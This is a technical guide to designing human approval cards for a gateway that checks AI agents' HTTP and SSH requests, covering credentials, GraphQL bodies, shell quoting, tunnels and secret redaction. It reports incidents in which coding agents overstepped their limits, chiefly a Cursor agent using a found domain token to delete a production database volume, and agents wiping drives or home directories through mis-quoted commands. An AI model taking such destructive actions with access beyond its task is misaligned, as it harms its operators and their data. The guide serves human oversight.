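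The card should show each query parameter on its own line, with its name and decoded value. On many services, a parameter such as `force=true` or `recursive=true` turns a small action into a large one. If a parameter appears twice, the card should show both copies, because some servers use the first and others the last. If there are no parameters, the card should say "no query parameters", because the reviewer won't notice a missing filter if the row is left out. For example, a service might delete old messages for `DELETE /messages?before=2024-01-01` but all messages for `DELETE /messages`. Where the operator knows that a filter limits a destructive action, a specific warning such as "no date limit: applies to all messages" is better.

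Some services accept a token in the address. The card has to mask it without hiding the parameter's name.

### Headers that change the meaning

A typical request has a dozen headers, and most of them, such as the name of the client program, don't affect the approval decision. The card should leave those out of the main view, although the digest still covers them. It should show any header that selects an account, customer or organisation, because that header can determine whose data the request affects. It should also show conditions such as `If-Match`, because the request may be acceptable only with them.

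Under a label such as "Other headers set by the agent", the card should show the name and value of each header the agent has set that the gateway doesn't recognise. These headers shouldn't be left out, because they could be harmful. Some servers use the `Host` header to choose between several sites at one address, so the gateway should refuse a request whose `Host` header doesn't match the destination on the card.

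### Credential identity

The card should show the credential's name, owner, environment, intended purpose, and permissions. The owner is the person or team whose account will appear in the service's records, and is often the best contact for questions. The environment should describe where the credential works, which may not be where the agent is working. For a token that works everywhere, the card should show "all environments", even if the agent is working in staging.

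A token's purpose and its permissions need separate lines because they often differ, as they did at PocketOS. Railway's own account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, lists the types of access Railway offers. An account token, the type the agent found, reaches everything in every workspace the account belongs to. A workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one project and can be limited to one environment. Outside apps can use OAuth, where the user grants specific permissions.

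Crane's post, written before Railway's, complains that customers couldn't restrict tokens at all. Abdelwahab replies that the right kind of token existed, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access. Both agree that a token made for managing domains could delete any volume in the account, which is the fact that matters for an approval card.

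Crane didn't know this. If Crane had registered the token with a gateway and described it from memory, both lines would have read "manages custom domains", and the card would have been wrong about the permissions. The gateway should therefore get the permissions from the service that issued the token, if the service offers a way to check. Otherwise the card should show "permissions not verified", and the reviewer should assume the token has full access.

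A token's purpose is more useful as a list of allowed operations than as a sentence. If the operator lists only adding and removing domains for the domain token, the gateway can check each request against the list and refuse a volume deletion without asking anyone. This limits what the agent can do with the token even when the service doesn't offer tokens with narrower permissions.

The gateway may also receive a request that already contains a real credential. The PocketOS agent found its token in a file, and it would still have done so with a gateway if the file had been left there. The gateway can't describe the owner or purpose of a credential it doesn't hold, so it should refuse the request, and the operator should find out where the agent got the credential.

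### The body

Most modern services use JSON. The card should list its fields one per line, with nested fields indented, and keep the types visible. Suppose an agent wants to update a user's account with this body:

```
{"role":"admin","expires":null,"limit":"500"}
```

The gateway could show it like this:

```
role      "admin"   (text)
expires   null      (empty value)
limit     "500"     (text)
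```

If the card doesn't show types, a reviewer can't distinguish an empty value from the word "null", or the number 500 from the text "500", which a server may reject or interpret differently. An empty value often clears a setting, so the empty expiry date in this request may make someone a permanent administrator. If the operator knows that the service works this way, the second line should read "removes the expiry date". The operator also needs to know which units the service uses. Some payment services count in cents, so an amount of 5000 means 50 dollars, and the card should show both the raw number and the converted amount. For a list, the card should show the number of items first, since a message to 4,312 recipients looks much like a message to three if only the first few are shown.

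Web forms are simpler because they contain only names and values, all text. The gateway decodes these and lists them like query parameters, including any repeated names.

A GraphQL request body puts its operation in a field named `query`, even when the operation is a mutation. That field can hold several operations, in which case the `operationName` field selects the one to run. The gateway should parse the text, find the selected operation, insert any values from the `variables` field, and show the result as a query or a mutation. Further down, it should list any operations that won't run and label them as such.

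The card should make the operation's name easy to see and list every field inside the operation, such as `volumeDelete`. The fields are reliable because the service defines what they do. The client chooses the name, so a mutation named `CheckStatus` can delete a volume. The name is also optional, and the PocketOS request had none. Some services accept a stored operation's identifier in place of its text. The gateway then needs a copy of the stored text, or it has to treat the body as unreadable.

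For a file upload, the card should show the file's name, size and digest, along with the type the gateway detects from the contents. The agent chooses the name, so `logo.png` may not be an image. Few reviewers can use a 64-character digest on its own, so the gateway should compare it with the digests of known files and show the result, such as "Identical to release 4.2 from the build server" or "No matching file".

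Some request bodies wrap one format inside another. 4ALLPORTAL's *HTTP Method Override* describes an API that lets clients send any request as a POST without URL parameters. The real method goes in a header, and the POST body holds the original query string and the original body, which is JSON stored as text. A gateway that parses only the outer layer would show two long strings. It needs a rule for this service that unpacks them and displays the request as if the agent had sent it normally.

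If the gateway can't decode a body, the card should show a label such as "Body: 48 KB, format unknown, the gateway cannot read it." An empty space would suggest that the request has no body. The same label fits a body that doesn't match its declared type. Reschke and colleagues forbid servers to guess a different type from the declared one for QUERY requests, but a server may still guess for other methods and may then read the body differently from the gateway. If such a request can change something important, refusing it is better than asking a person to approve contents that nobody has read.

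GET and DELETE requests normally have no body. RFC 9110 gives such a body no general meaning and warns that some servers will reject the request as a possible attack. The gateway should also refuse a GET or DELETE request with a body, unless the operator knows that the service uses the body.

### Turning identifiers into names

Even a perfectly parsed request may contain nothing that a person recognises. Claw Patrol's *Introduction* describes how Deno's gateway splits a Kubernetes address into an action, a type of resource, a namespace and a name. This works well because Kubernetes puts readable names in its addresses. Railway's request contained only `3d2c42fb-...`, which parsing alone cannot identify as the production database.

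Before sending the card, the gateway has to make a read-only request to Railway, using its own credential, to retrieve the volume's name, project and environment, and the program that uses it. The agent must have no part in this lookup, which is meant to check the agent's assumptions. The card then shows the name next to the identifier, with the source and time of the lookup. The identifier has to stay because two volumes can have the same name and the request contains only the identifier.

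The names people choose can go out of date, so a volume called `test-2` may have held live data for a year. The environment and the program that uses the volume are better evidence than its name. So is the time of the last change, since a volume that received data a minute ago is probably in use.

When a lookup fails, the card should show the reason. "Railway did not answer within five seconds" suggests trying again. "The gateway lacks permission to view this volume" suggests that the volume is outside the projects the operator had in mind. "Not found" is ambiguous because RFC 9110 lets a server return a 404 to hide something that exists, so a reviewer who assumes there is nothing to delete could be badly wrong. In each case, the card should keep the row, show the bare identifier and add "could be production". It should never use a name supplied by the agent instead. The gateway can reasonably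 refuse a deletion until the lookup works.

### The PocketOS request on three cards

The cards below are reconstructions. They assume that a gateway held the token and that the agent's request went through it. The agent's explanation and the credential's name are invented, and the other details come from Crane and Abdelwahab. The simplest card would give only a summary of the task:

```
Cursor wants to use Railway
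Task: fix a credential mismatch in staging
```

Most reviewers would approve this, since they would have no reason to refuse. When Crane later asked the agent what had happened, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but if this one is right, the summary would have passed the agent's mistake on to the reviewer.

A card with the method and address is accurate and hardly more useful:

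```
Cursor wants to POST
https://backboard.railway.app/graphql/v2
```

The host does belong to Railway, and every request to this API uses the same path. A careful reviewer could deny the request for lack of information, but would then have to deny every other request to the API for the same reason.

The complete card starts with an effect line, a one-sentence statement that the gateway produces from the request and its lookup:

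```
EFFECT       Deletes the volume that holds the production database
UNDO         None through the API. Backups on the volume go too.

METHOD       POST (GraphQL mutation: changes data)
DESTINATION  https://backboard.railway.app   port 443
PATH         /graphql/v2   (no query parameters)
OPERATION    volumeDelete   (the agent gave no operation name)
  volumeId   "3d2c42fb-..."   (text)
TARGET       PocketOS production database
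             Environment: production
             Source: gateway lookup at Railway

CREDENTIAL   railway-domains
  Owner      Jer Crane, PocketOS
  Works in   All environments
  Purpose    Add and remove custom domains
  Permits    Everything in the account

AGENT        Cursor, working in staging
AGENT'S EXPLANATION (not verified)
             "Fixing a credential mismatch in staging"
```

A real card would show the full identifier. The clearest reason to deny this request is that the credential is for managing web domains, which doesn't require deleting a disk. Another is that the target is outside staging, where the agent was supposed to be working. Either reason would justify denial even if the deletion were easy to undo.

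Unlike the environment, the token's purpose can also be shown without a lookup. If Railway hadn't responded, the card would still have shown `volumeDelete` on an unknown volume with a token meant for domains. The permissions line explains why the request would succeed, but a reviewer could have denied the request even if that line had been marked "not verified".

The undo line is the easiest to get wrong, and it should count only the undo that the customer can use. At the time, Railway's dashboard kept a deleted volume for 48 hours, while Abdelwahab confirms that the API deleted it at once. A reviewer who knew only the dashboard would have expected to have two days to undo the deletion. Crane quotes Railway's documentation as warning that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and PocketOS first had to restart from a three-month-old copy. Railway recovered the data, after two days according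 to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. But Crane had no way to start that recovery, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it was possible.

Railway has since changed its API so that deletions there also wait 48 hours, and it now delays deleting backups too. The undo line above would therefore be wrong today. Operators who write such notes should date them and recheck them whenever the service changes.

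## What to show for an SSH command

Unlike the fields of an HTTP request, the words of an SSH command have no fixed boundaries. A shell on the server decides where each word begins and ends, so if a pair of quotation marks disappears on the way, the command may delete the wrong files.

Suppose an agent at acme has to remove an old directory, `/srv/old data`, from the database server `db1`. It runs this line in the shell on its own machine:

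```
ssh deploy@db1 rm -rf "/srv/old data"
```

`rm` deletes files, `-r` includes everything inside a directory, and `-f` turns off confirmation prompts and errors about missing files. The command deletes two other paths and leaves `/srv/old data` in place, even though the quotation marks appear to keep the two halves of the name together.

### How the quotation marks get lost

The shell on the agent's machine processes the line first. It uses the quotation marks to group `/srv/old data` into one argument, then discards them. The `ssh` program receives a list of arguments, with no sign that the last one was quoted.

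OpenSSH, the most common SSH software, treats everything after the destination as the command. According to OpenBSD's *ssh*, the manual for the OpenSSH client, the client joins any extra arguments to the command with spaces before sending it. For example, if the arguments are `rm`, `-rf` and `/srv/old data`, the client sends `rm -rf /srv/old data`.

The client sends this text to the server in an "exec" request. Section 6.5 of *The Secure Shell (SSH) Connection Protocol* (RFC 4254; Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006) defines that request with a single string for the command. The request has no field for a list of arguments, so any grouping has to be written into the string.

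OpenSSH's server passes the string to the `deploy` account's login shell, which splits it at the spaces and runs `rm` on `/srv/old` and `data`. Because `data` has no leading slash, `rm` looks for it in the starting directory, normally the account's home, and deletes `/home/deploy/data`. If neither path exists, `-f` makes `rm` report success anyway, so the agent has no reason to suspect a mistake.

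People make this mistake too. Debian's manual for the quoting tool *shell-quote* gives a harmless example in which `ssh host touch 'hi there'` creates two files, `hi` and `there`. A May 2023 thread on the OpenSSH developers' mailing list described the feature as "a footgun" in its title. One participant couldn't find any mention of joining the arguments in their copy of the manual, and Candler (2023), in *command [argument ...] in ssh(1)*, replied with the passage from a recent version.

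*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In one, malformed quoting made a command wipe an entire drive. The reports mostly concern commands run on the user's own machine, and they can't show how often such errors happen. But a command sent over SSH often passes through two shells instead of one, so the agent has another chance to get the quoting wrong.

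The correct line puts the whole remote command inside its own quotation marks:

```
ssh deploy@db1 "rm -rf '/srv/old data'"
```

The local shell removes the outer quotes, and the inner quotes reach the server, where the login shell uses them to treat the path as a single argument.

### The two commands on cards

The card must show the exact command string, because the server receives nothing else. The line the agent typed would mislead the reviewer, since it contains quotation marks that the server never gets. For the faulty command, the central part of the card should look like this:

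```
EFFECT    Deletes two paths and everything in them

COMMAND   rm -rf /srv/old data

WORDS     rm
          -rf
          /srv/old
          data             (relative path: /home/deploy/data)
```

For the correct command, it should look like this:

```
EFFECT    Deletes one path and everything in it

COMMAND   rm -rf '/srv/old data'

WORDS     rm
          -rf
          /srv/old data    (one path, contains a space)
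```

A hurried reviewer could miss the difference between the two command lines, but "two paths" is hard to miss if the task was to remove one directory. The gateway can also run a read-only command on the server to look up the paths, then add the results to the card before sending it. "/srv/old: 41 GB, last changed 2 minutes ago" would be a good reason to deny the request. "/srv/old: not found" would suggest that the agent has the name wrong.

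### Commands that arrive as a list

Many agent tools pass a command as a list of arguments, such as `["rm", "-rf", "/srv/old data"]`. A gateway that accepts lists has to turn them into a string, and joining the items with spaces would repeat the OpenSSH client's behaviour. The `join` function in Python's *shlex*, a standard module for handling shell text, puts quotation marks around every item that needs them:

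```
shlex.join(["rm", "-rf", "/srv/old data"])
rm -rf '/srv/old data'
```

Quoting also stops the shell from interpreting special characters. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that tried to delete a file named `~` but deleted the user's home directory, because an unquoted `~` stands for that directory. `shlex.join` would write the name as `'~'`, which refers only to the file.

The card should still show the string and not the list. If a bug makes the gateway join the items with plain spaces, a card with the list would show the intended path while the server deleted the other two. With the string on the card, the reviewer can see the bug's effect.

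Correct quoting also depends on the shell that will read it. Python's documentation warns that the module is only for Unix shells, and that its quoting can allow unintended commands to run on others, such as those on Windows. The GNU Emacs Lisp manual gives an example in which the argument `foo > bar` is quoted as `foo\ \>\ bar` for Unix and as `"foo > bar"` for Windows. The operator should therefore record each account's login shell, and the gateway should refuse lists for accounts with no recorded shell.

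Shell operators don't work in a command sent as a list. If an agent sends `["cd", "/srv/app", "&&", "ls"]`, `shlex.join` produces `cd /srv/app '&&' ls`. The shell treats the quoted `&&` as an ordinary word, and the command fails. The gateway shouldn't remove the quotation marks, because it would have to guess which items the agent meant as operators. The agent can resend the command as a string.

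SafeHell, the SSH approval tool for a user's own computer, avoids the conversion by asking for the remote command as one quoted string. For the directory at acme, the agent would run:

```
safehell exec db1 --reason "remove old data" -- "rm -rf '/srv/old data'"
```

The window would show `rm -rf '/srv/old data'` and wait for a `y`. This leaves the quoting to the agent, which can still get it wrong, but any mistake then appears in the text the reviewer reads. A `y` is meant to approve one command, although by default suiflex lets it cover a byte-identical command for another 300 seconds.

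### Reading the command word by word

A list of words under the command helps the reviewer notice a stray space. The list is less reliable than the command itself because, to produce it, the gateway must predict what a shell on another machine will do.

What an SSH command does depends partly on the server. In `rm -rf $BACKUP_DIR/*`, the shell replaces `$BACKUP_DIR` with a value set on the server. If the variable has no value there, the command becomes `rm -rf /*`, which deletes everything the account can delete. The `*` matches whatever files exist when the command runs. In `kill $(cat /run/app.pid)`, the shell runs the inner command first and inserts its output, so the command text doesn't include the ID of the process to stop.

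The breakdown should mark each of these as unknown instead of leaving them as ordinary words:

```
COMMAND   rm -rf $BACKUP_DIR/*

WORDS     rm
          -rf
          $BACKUP_DIR/*    NOT KNOWN: db1 fills in the variable
                           and the list of files
```

For a wildcard, the gateway can list and count the files that match now and show when it checked, though more matching files may appear before the command runs. If a destructive command contains a variable, it is usually better to refuse the command. The agent can look up the value with a harmless command and then ask to delete the literal path. If a script needs the variable, `${BACKUP_DIR:?}` makes a standard Unix shell stop when the value is missing or empty.

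The gateway also has to separate commands that share a line. Python's `shlex.split`, which splits a string into words, doesn't do this by default. It turns `systemctl status app; reboot` into four words, one of which is `app;`, so `reboot`, which restarts the whole machine, looks like another argument to the status check. The module has a setting that separates the operators, but its documentation says that this still isn't a full shell parser. A gateway should use a full parser for the login shell and put each command on a numbered line, with the operator that connects it to the next. If the parser can't handle the whole string, the card should show the string with the note "could not be broken down".

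This matters because agents tend to write long one-liners. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a prompt from Codex for a task that amounted to replacing one word in a file. The command checks that the file exists and prints an error if it doesn't, makes the replacement, then searches the file to confirm it. Only the second step changes anything, and a numbered breakdown would let the card mark it.

The word list should never determine what runs. OpenClaw, which had the fault of showing a tidied command in an approval prompt, now has a setting that highlights the parts of a command in its web prompts. The setting is off by default and affects only the display, not the rules or the command that runs.

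Even the exact string may differ from what the server runs. An administrator can limit a key to one job, such as a backup, by attaching a forced command to it. The server then runs that command whatever the client asks for, and puts the client's text in a variable called `SSH_ORIGINAL_COMMAND`. If the operator has set up a forced command, the card should show it next to the agent's string, labelled as the command that will run.

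### The server and the account

A command that is routine on one server can be disastrous on another, and the name `db1` doesn't identify the server. It may be an alias from a configuration file that sets the real host name, port, user and route. Running `ssh -G db1` prints, without connecting, the settings that OpenSSH would use. The gateway should resolve aliases from its own configuration, which the agent can't edit, and the card should show both the alias and the settings it resolves to.

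SafeHell keeps its aliases in a file in the project folder, where a coding agent can usually change them. suiflex limits the danger by tying each stored password to an exact host, port and user name, so changing an alias can't send the password to a different server.

A card for a restart on acme's database server could look like this:

```
EFFECT       Restarts the database service; open connections drop

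COMMAND      sudo systemctl restart postgresql
INPUT        None

SERVER       db-prod-3.acme.example   port 22   (alias: db1)
  Used for   PRODUCTION, customer database
  Host key   Matches the key recorded on 3 March 2026
  Route      Through bastion.acme.example
LOGIN        deploy, with the key "deploy-prod"
RUNS AS      root, through sudo
STARTS IN    /home/deploy
```

The label "production" should come from the operator's inventory and not from the host name or the agent. If the server isn't in the inventory, the card should show "environment unknown".

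`sudo` runs a command as another user, by default `root`, so a card that shows only the login name would make `deploy` look less powerful than it is. `sudo` applies only to the command it precedes, so in `sudo cat /etc/app.conf | tee /tmp/copy`, `cat` runs as `root` and `tee` runs as `deploy`. When a line contains several commands, the breakdown should show which account runs each one.

The fingerprint of the server's key (the host key) is a digest, which OpenSSH normally displays as 43 letters, digits and symbols. A reviewer can't judge such a string by looking at it. According to OpenBSD's manual, these strings are hard to compare, and OpenSSH can generate small pictures from the key to help, but a similar picture doesn't prove that the key is the same. The gateway should compare the keys and show the result in words.

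If the server's host key matches the recorded one, one line on the card is enough. If the key has changed, the gateway should refuse to connect. Someone may have reinstalled the server, or another machine may have taken its place, and the card can't show which happened. An impostor would receive any password used to log in. With key-based login, it couldn't learn the private key, but it would still receive the command and its input, and could send back false results. The operator can check and record the new key when no agent request is waiting.

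An unknown key is harder to decide about. SafeHell rejects changed keys but asks the user about new ones. Asking is reasonable for a single developer who has just rented a server and can find the fingerprint in the hosting company's dashboard. A shared production gateway should refuse unknown keys, because acme can list the keys of all its servers in advance, as OpenBSD's manual recommends. If a gateway does ask, it should ask about the key separately from the command, since the answer also applies to every later connection.

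Some servers can be reached only through another server, called a jump host. With the `-J` option, OpenSSH connects to the jump host and forwards an encrypted connection from there to the target, so the command runs only on the target. The gateway has to check both host keys, and the card should show the route.

An agent may instead send the jump host a command that contains `ssh`, such as `ssh db1 systemctl restart postgresql`. The gateway receives a command for the jump host, but the restart happens on `db1`, and the second login uses a credential that the gateway doesn't control. The gateway should refuse the command and tell the agent to name `db1` as the target. It should also refuse agent forwarding (the `-A` option), which lets software on the remote machine use keys held on the client. OpenBSD advises caution with that option and suggests a jump host as a safer choice.

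### Text sent through standard input

Consider this line:

```
ssh deploy@db1 bash -s < cleanup.sh
```

The shell on the agent's machine handles the `<`, so the exact command string is only `bash -s`. This starts a shell on the server that runs whatever arrives on its standard input, the stream of data a program reads while it runs. The SSH client sends the whole script through that stream after the exec request, so a card with only the command would not show what the script does. The same is true of `psql shop < changes.sql`, where the input is a set of database commands.

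The gateway therefore has to collect the input before it creates the card. SSH sends the input in separate messages after the exec request, so the gateway provisionally accepts the request, stores the data until the client marks the end of the input, and then asks the reviewer. A simpler interface has the agent submit the input in its own field. In both cases, the card shows the input under the command, and the digest covers it.

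If the agent declares no input, the gateway should close the input stream at once, so that nothing can be added after the approval. If the input is too long to read or has no end, the gateway should refuse it. The exception is a large data file that the command only stores, which the card can treat as a file transfer.

The client can also send environment variables, which are named settings that programs read when they start. Some change which program a command name runs. Ylonen and Lonvick warn that setting them without control can be a security hazard and recommend a list of permitted names. A gateway should allow only names on that list, and the card should show each variable sent, with its value.

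### Code inside a command, and code on the server

A command like `python3 -c '...'` contains a whole program between its quotation marks. The reviewer can see the code, but a shell breakdown shows it as one long word. The card should name the language and print the code on separate lines below the exact command string. If the code is more than a few lines, the gateway can request it as a script through standard input, which avoids the extra layer of quoting. The gateway should reject a command that decodes a block of text and runs the result, because the reviewer can't read the encoded text on the card.

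OpenClaw has a strict setting that requires approval for inline code, such as `python -c`, `node -e` and `perl -e`, even when the operator has put the interpreter on the list of allowed programs. Choosing "allow always" for one of these commands doesn't add it to the list. This is sensible, because an operator can allow Python without knowing what the code passed to it will do.

A script already on the server is worse, because its code isn't in the request. Zhong and colleagues count uninformative approval prompts as a cause in 31 of their 290 reports. They give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs any code in the file. Build commands can be just as opaque. `cargo build`, for example, may run scripts from packages that other people wrote while compiling a Rust program.

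For `bash /opt/release.sh`, the gateway should fetch the script and show its text, its owner and when it last changed. A comparison with a reviewed version is often more useful than the full text. "Identical to release.sh in acme/deploy, reviewed 12 May" lets the reviewer rely on an earlier review, and "differs in 3 lines" means they only have to read those lines. The card should also show whether the agent's login can edit the script. If the gateway can't read the file, the card should show "runs code that the gateway cannot read", and on a production server the gateway should refuse the command by default.

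Zhong and colleagues go further and argue that neither people nor agents can reliably work out what a command will do to files, so approving command text is the wrong check. Their alternative, YoloFS, is a Linux filesystem that lets the agent run commands, holds back the changes, and shows the user which files changed before making the changes permanent. Agents noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and YoloFS held back all the changes for the user to review.

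The objection is a good one for commands that only change files, and a list of changed files is better evidence than any prediction from the command's text. But the operator would have to install the filesystem on every server, and the filesystem can't hold back a service restart, an email or a database command sent to another machine, so those still need a decision beforehand.

### File transfers

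SFTP is the usual way to copy files over SSH. The client asks the server to start a "subsystem" by name, rather than sending a command string, and then sends binary messages that open, write, rename or delete files. Recent versions of OpenSSH's `scp` program also use SFTP by default. If a card shows only "start sftp", the person who approves it allows all of those operations at once.

A gateway can parse SFTP messages and ask about each change, or it can refuse SFTP and offer its own transfer function. SafeHell does the latter. For an upload, its window shows the command `base64 -d > '<path>'` with the real path filled in. The reviewer can see which file the upload will replace, but the command doesn't include the new contents.

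An upload card therefore needs the same file details as an HTTP upload card. It should also show whether a file already exists at the destination path and, for a text file, which lines will change. A download card needs the remote path, the file size and where the copy will be saved. SafeHell accepts only local paths inside the project folder and limits transfers to 1 MiB by default. It saves a downloaded file to disk without sending the contents to the agent. However, the agent can open the file afterwards, so suiflex advises users to treat approving a transfer as giving the agent the file.

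### Sessions and tunnels that stay open

If the client sends a "shell" request instead of an exec request, the server starts an interactive session. The agent can then type commands until the session ends, all under one approval that the reviewer gave before seeing any of them. Some exec requests have the same result. `sudo -i` opens a shell as `root`, and `psql` or `python3` without arguments waits for input.

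The gateway should refuse interactive sessions and have the agent send separate commands. Reviewing each line as the agent types it is of limited use, because the same line means different things in a shell, a text editor and a password prompt. Sending separate commands is little extra work for the agent. Each command starts a new shell in the home directory, so the agent has to write `cd /srv/app && ./migrate` instead of changing directory once. If the operator has to allow a session in an emergency, the card should show "Nobody will review what the agent types", along with the account and when the gateway will close the session.

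Port forwarding sends other traffic through the SSH connection. With `-L 5432:localhost:5432`, a program on the agent's machine can reach the database on the server as if it were local, and the SSH card shows none of the database commands. With `-N`, SSH runs no remote command. Ylonen and Lonvick specify that forwarded connections are independent of sessions, so they can continue after the approved command has finished.

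The gateway should refuse forwarding by default and send the agent to a gateway that can read the traffic, such as Claw Patrol for a Postgres database. If the operator allows a tunnel, the card should show both ends, the programs or machines that can use it, and a closing time that the gateway enforces. The gateway should always refuse the `-D` option, because it lets whoever uses the tunnel choose any destination later, so the card can't show where the traffic will go.

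The gateway has to check the SSH messages themselves, not just look for these options in the agent's command line. OpenBSD's manual describes a key sequence that adds forwarding in the middle of a session, and a way to request it over an existing connection without running a command. The protocol also allows several sessions on one connection. For each approval, the gateway should pass on one exec request with the permitted variables and the approved input, reject every other request, and close the connection when the command ends. The agent therefore can't be given a connection that is already logged in unless the gateway continues to filter it.

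SafeHell gets a similar result by giving agents only a few functions. Agents can list servers, run a command, start a long-running command and read its output, and copy a file to or from a server. There is no function for opening a shell or a tunnel.

### Why `ssh-add -c` cannot replace the card

OpenSSH already includes a confirmation prompt that may look like a ready-made approval step. The prompt comes from `ssh-agent`, a program that keeps private keys in memory and signs for SSH clients, and is unrelated to AI agents. McCanna's *Giving coding agents ssh access without disclosing secrets* describes using `ssh-agent` to let a coding agent log in to servers without seeing the key. If the user adds a key with `ssh-add -c`, `ssh-agent` asks for confirmation before anyone uses that key to log in, according to Arch Linux's copy of the *ssh-add* manual.

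The confirmation prompt in `ssh-agent`'s source code, Ylonen's *ssh-agent.c* (2025), reads "Allow use of key", followed by the key's label and fingerprint. However it is worded, the prompt can't show the command, because `ssh-agent` never receives it. The data to be signed consists of a connection identifier, the user name, the key, a few technical fields and, in a newer version, the server's key. The client sends the command after login, over an encrypted connection that doesn't involve `ssh-agent`.

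The prompt also appears once per login. If the client keeps the connection open and reuses it, ten commands can follow one confirmation.

A newer feature, described in OpenSSH's *PROTOCOL.agent*, restricts a key to chosen destinations. For such a key, the prompt adds the user name and the words "to listed host", without naming the host. A source code comment lists displaying the host as a to-do. Even if the prompt named the host, the reviewer would know only where the login goes.

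Kogan, Stern and colleagues at Stanford tried to close this gap for people who work through servers they don't fully trust. They presented the idea in *The Case For Secure Delegation* (2017) and released a prototype, *Guardian Agent* (2020). Its documentation compares a normal `ssh-agent` signature to a blank cheque. Guardian Agent asks the user to approve the requesting machine, the server and the command, then logs in itself and starts the approved command. It hands over the connection only after telling the server to accept no more sessions on it.

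The instruction to reject further requests works only if the server supports it. OpenSSH does, but GitHub's server didn't, so Kogan and Stern could check the machines involved there but not the command. A gateway that stays in the middle of the connection doesn't need the server's support, because it can reject further requests itself.

`ssh-add -c` is still worth turning on for a developer's personal keys on a machine where an agent runs. If its confirmation prompt appears when the developer hasn't started a login, some program is trying to use the key without going through the gateway.

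## Redacting secrets while keeping the facts the reviewer needs

A card that shows every header, body field and command in full will eventually show a password. The card stays in a Slack channel's history and may appear on a phone's lock screen, and the gateway keeps a copy in its log. Anyone who can read the card in one of those places could use the password.

According to Johnson's *Introducing HAR Sanitizer*, an attacker used a stolen session token against Cloudflare, an internet security company, in October 2023. The attacker had taken session tokens from HAR files in the customer support system of Okta, which provides login services. A HAR file records every request and response in a browser session, and support staff use it to find faults. It can also contain the tokens that keep the user logged in.

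Hiding too much is also dangerous. Terraform, a program for managing servers and cloud services, prints a plan of its changes so that a person can check them first. If one setting in a block is sensitive, Terraform may hide the whole block. *Terraform marks entire blocks as sensitive*, by DanielMcDonaldPOR, describes a plan that hid even the name of the variable that would change. George, who had the same problem, wrote in the forum post *Elastic Beanstalk* that "currently I am deploying blindly". The only solution George could see was to stop marking values as sensitive, which would have shown the secrets again.

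Redaction replaces a secret value on the card with a label, and it should remove nothing else. The surest way to keep a secret off the card is to add it to the request only after someone has approved the request. Where that isn't possible, the gateway should mask the places where secrets usually appear, then search the remaining text for anything that looks like one. It has to do both before the card is sent to Slack or a phone.

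### Keeping the secret out of the request

If the agent writes the placeholder `{{github_pat}}` and the gateway replaces it with the token after approval, the card never contains the token. fnox's *Credential proxy* is the manual for a tool that works this way. It describes a log that records each request's method, domain and path, and the name of the secret used, but never its value. A card can also show the secret's name without its value.

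The gateway also has to limit where it puts the real value. fnox replaces a placeholder only in a header that the operator has named, and only for a matching host, method and path. If an agent pastes the placeholder into a Slack message, fnox leaves it unchanged, whereas a gateway that replaced placeholders anywhere in a request would post the real token to the channel. When a service needs a secret in the request body, the operator should name the exact field, and the card should show that the gateway will fill it in.

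Simple replacement doesn't work for some credentials. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* lists two that its proxy can't replace. Amazon's request-signing scheme needs the key to compute each signature, and Google's client software makes its own tokens from a service-account file. An agent that uses either still holds a real credential. Permit.io's *Credentials & Connections* describes a gateway that solves the Amazon case by signing requests itself with temporary credentials.

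Placeholders also don't cover passwords the agent makes up or tokens it finds in files, so the gateway still has to check each request for secrets.

### Masking the usual places

| Where the secret is | What to hide | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| `Authorization` header | The token or password | The scheme, such as Bearer or Basic, and the credential identity |
| `Cookie` header | Each cookie's value | Each cookie's name |
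| API-key headers, such as `x-api-key` | The value | The header's name and the credential identity |
| User information in a URL (`https://name:password@host`) | The password, and the name if the service accepts a token there | The host, and the name of an ordinary account |
| Query parameters that hold a token or signature | The value | The parameter's name and all other parameters |
| Body fields that the operator has declared secret | The value | The field's name and type, and whether the value is new |

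The gateway should refuse a request that arrives with a real credential in its headers and mask that credential in the refusal notice and the log, as it would on an approval card.

OpenTelemetry's *URL*, part of a standard for recording what programs do, recommends replacing a sensitive URL parameter's value but keeping its name, as in `color=blue&sig=REDACTED`. By default, it masks the values of only four parameters. The list omits `key`, which can carry an API key for Google's Gemini service, and `X-Amz-Signature`, which Amazon's newer signed links use. It includes `AWSAccessKeyId`, which identifies an Amazon key but isn't the secret part, so masking its value removes a clue to whose key the request uses.

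Redacting by field name misses secrets in unexpected places. Okta's *Sanitizing HTTP Traces* warns that its upload filter can miss a password in a field with an uncommon name, and advises users to search the cleaned file for the password they typed. A copy of a secret can also appear elsewhere in the same document. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-41971* (2026) reports that Argo CD, which installs software on Kubernetes clusters, masked a secret's own fields when it displayed changes but could still show the values in an annotation that held an earlier copy of the whole document.

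Broad name rules also hide harmless fields. A rule that masks any name containing "token" or "key" would hide `max_tokens`, a length limit for a language model, and the `key` that identifies an issue in an issue tracker. If the agent's request would delete that issue, the card wouldn't show the reviewer which issue it is. Declaring secret fields separately for each service and path is better.

Another approach is to hide everything except approved fields. Vault, HashiCorp's program for storing secrets, does roughly this in its audit log. HashiCorp's *Audit devices* says the log hashes most text values but leaves numbers and true/false values readable, and *How to log data in audit devices without it being HMAC'd* explains how to exempt chosen fields. On an approval card, these defaults would show a payment's amount but hide the payee, and reveal a PIN sent as a number. They suit a log better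 than a card, because a reviewer has to decide before the request runs.

### Searching the remaining text

Pattern rules match known formats, such as the `ghp_` at the start of many GitHub tokens or the first line of a private key. They miss secrets without a fixed format, including most passwords.

Entropy rules flag text that seems random. They commonly use Shannon's formula, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the string's characters that are character i, and H is in bits per character. The password `Summer2026!` scores about 3.1. A Git commit identifier of 40 hexadecimal digits typically scores about 3.7, so a threshold low enough to catch that password would also hide which version of the software the agent wants to install. It would also hide the volume identifier in the PocketOS request.

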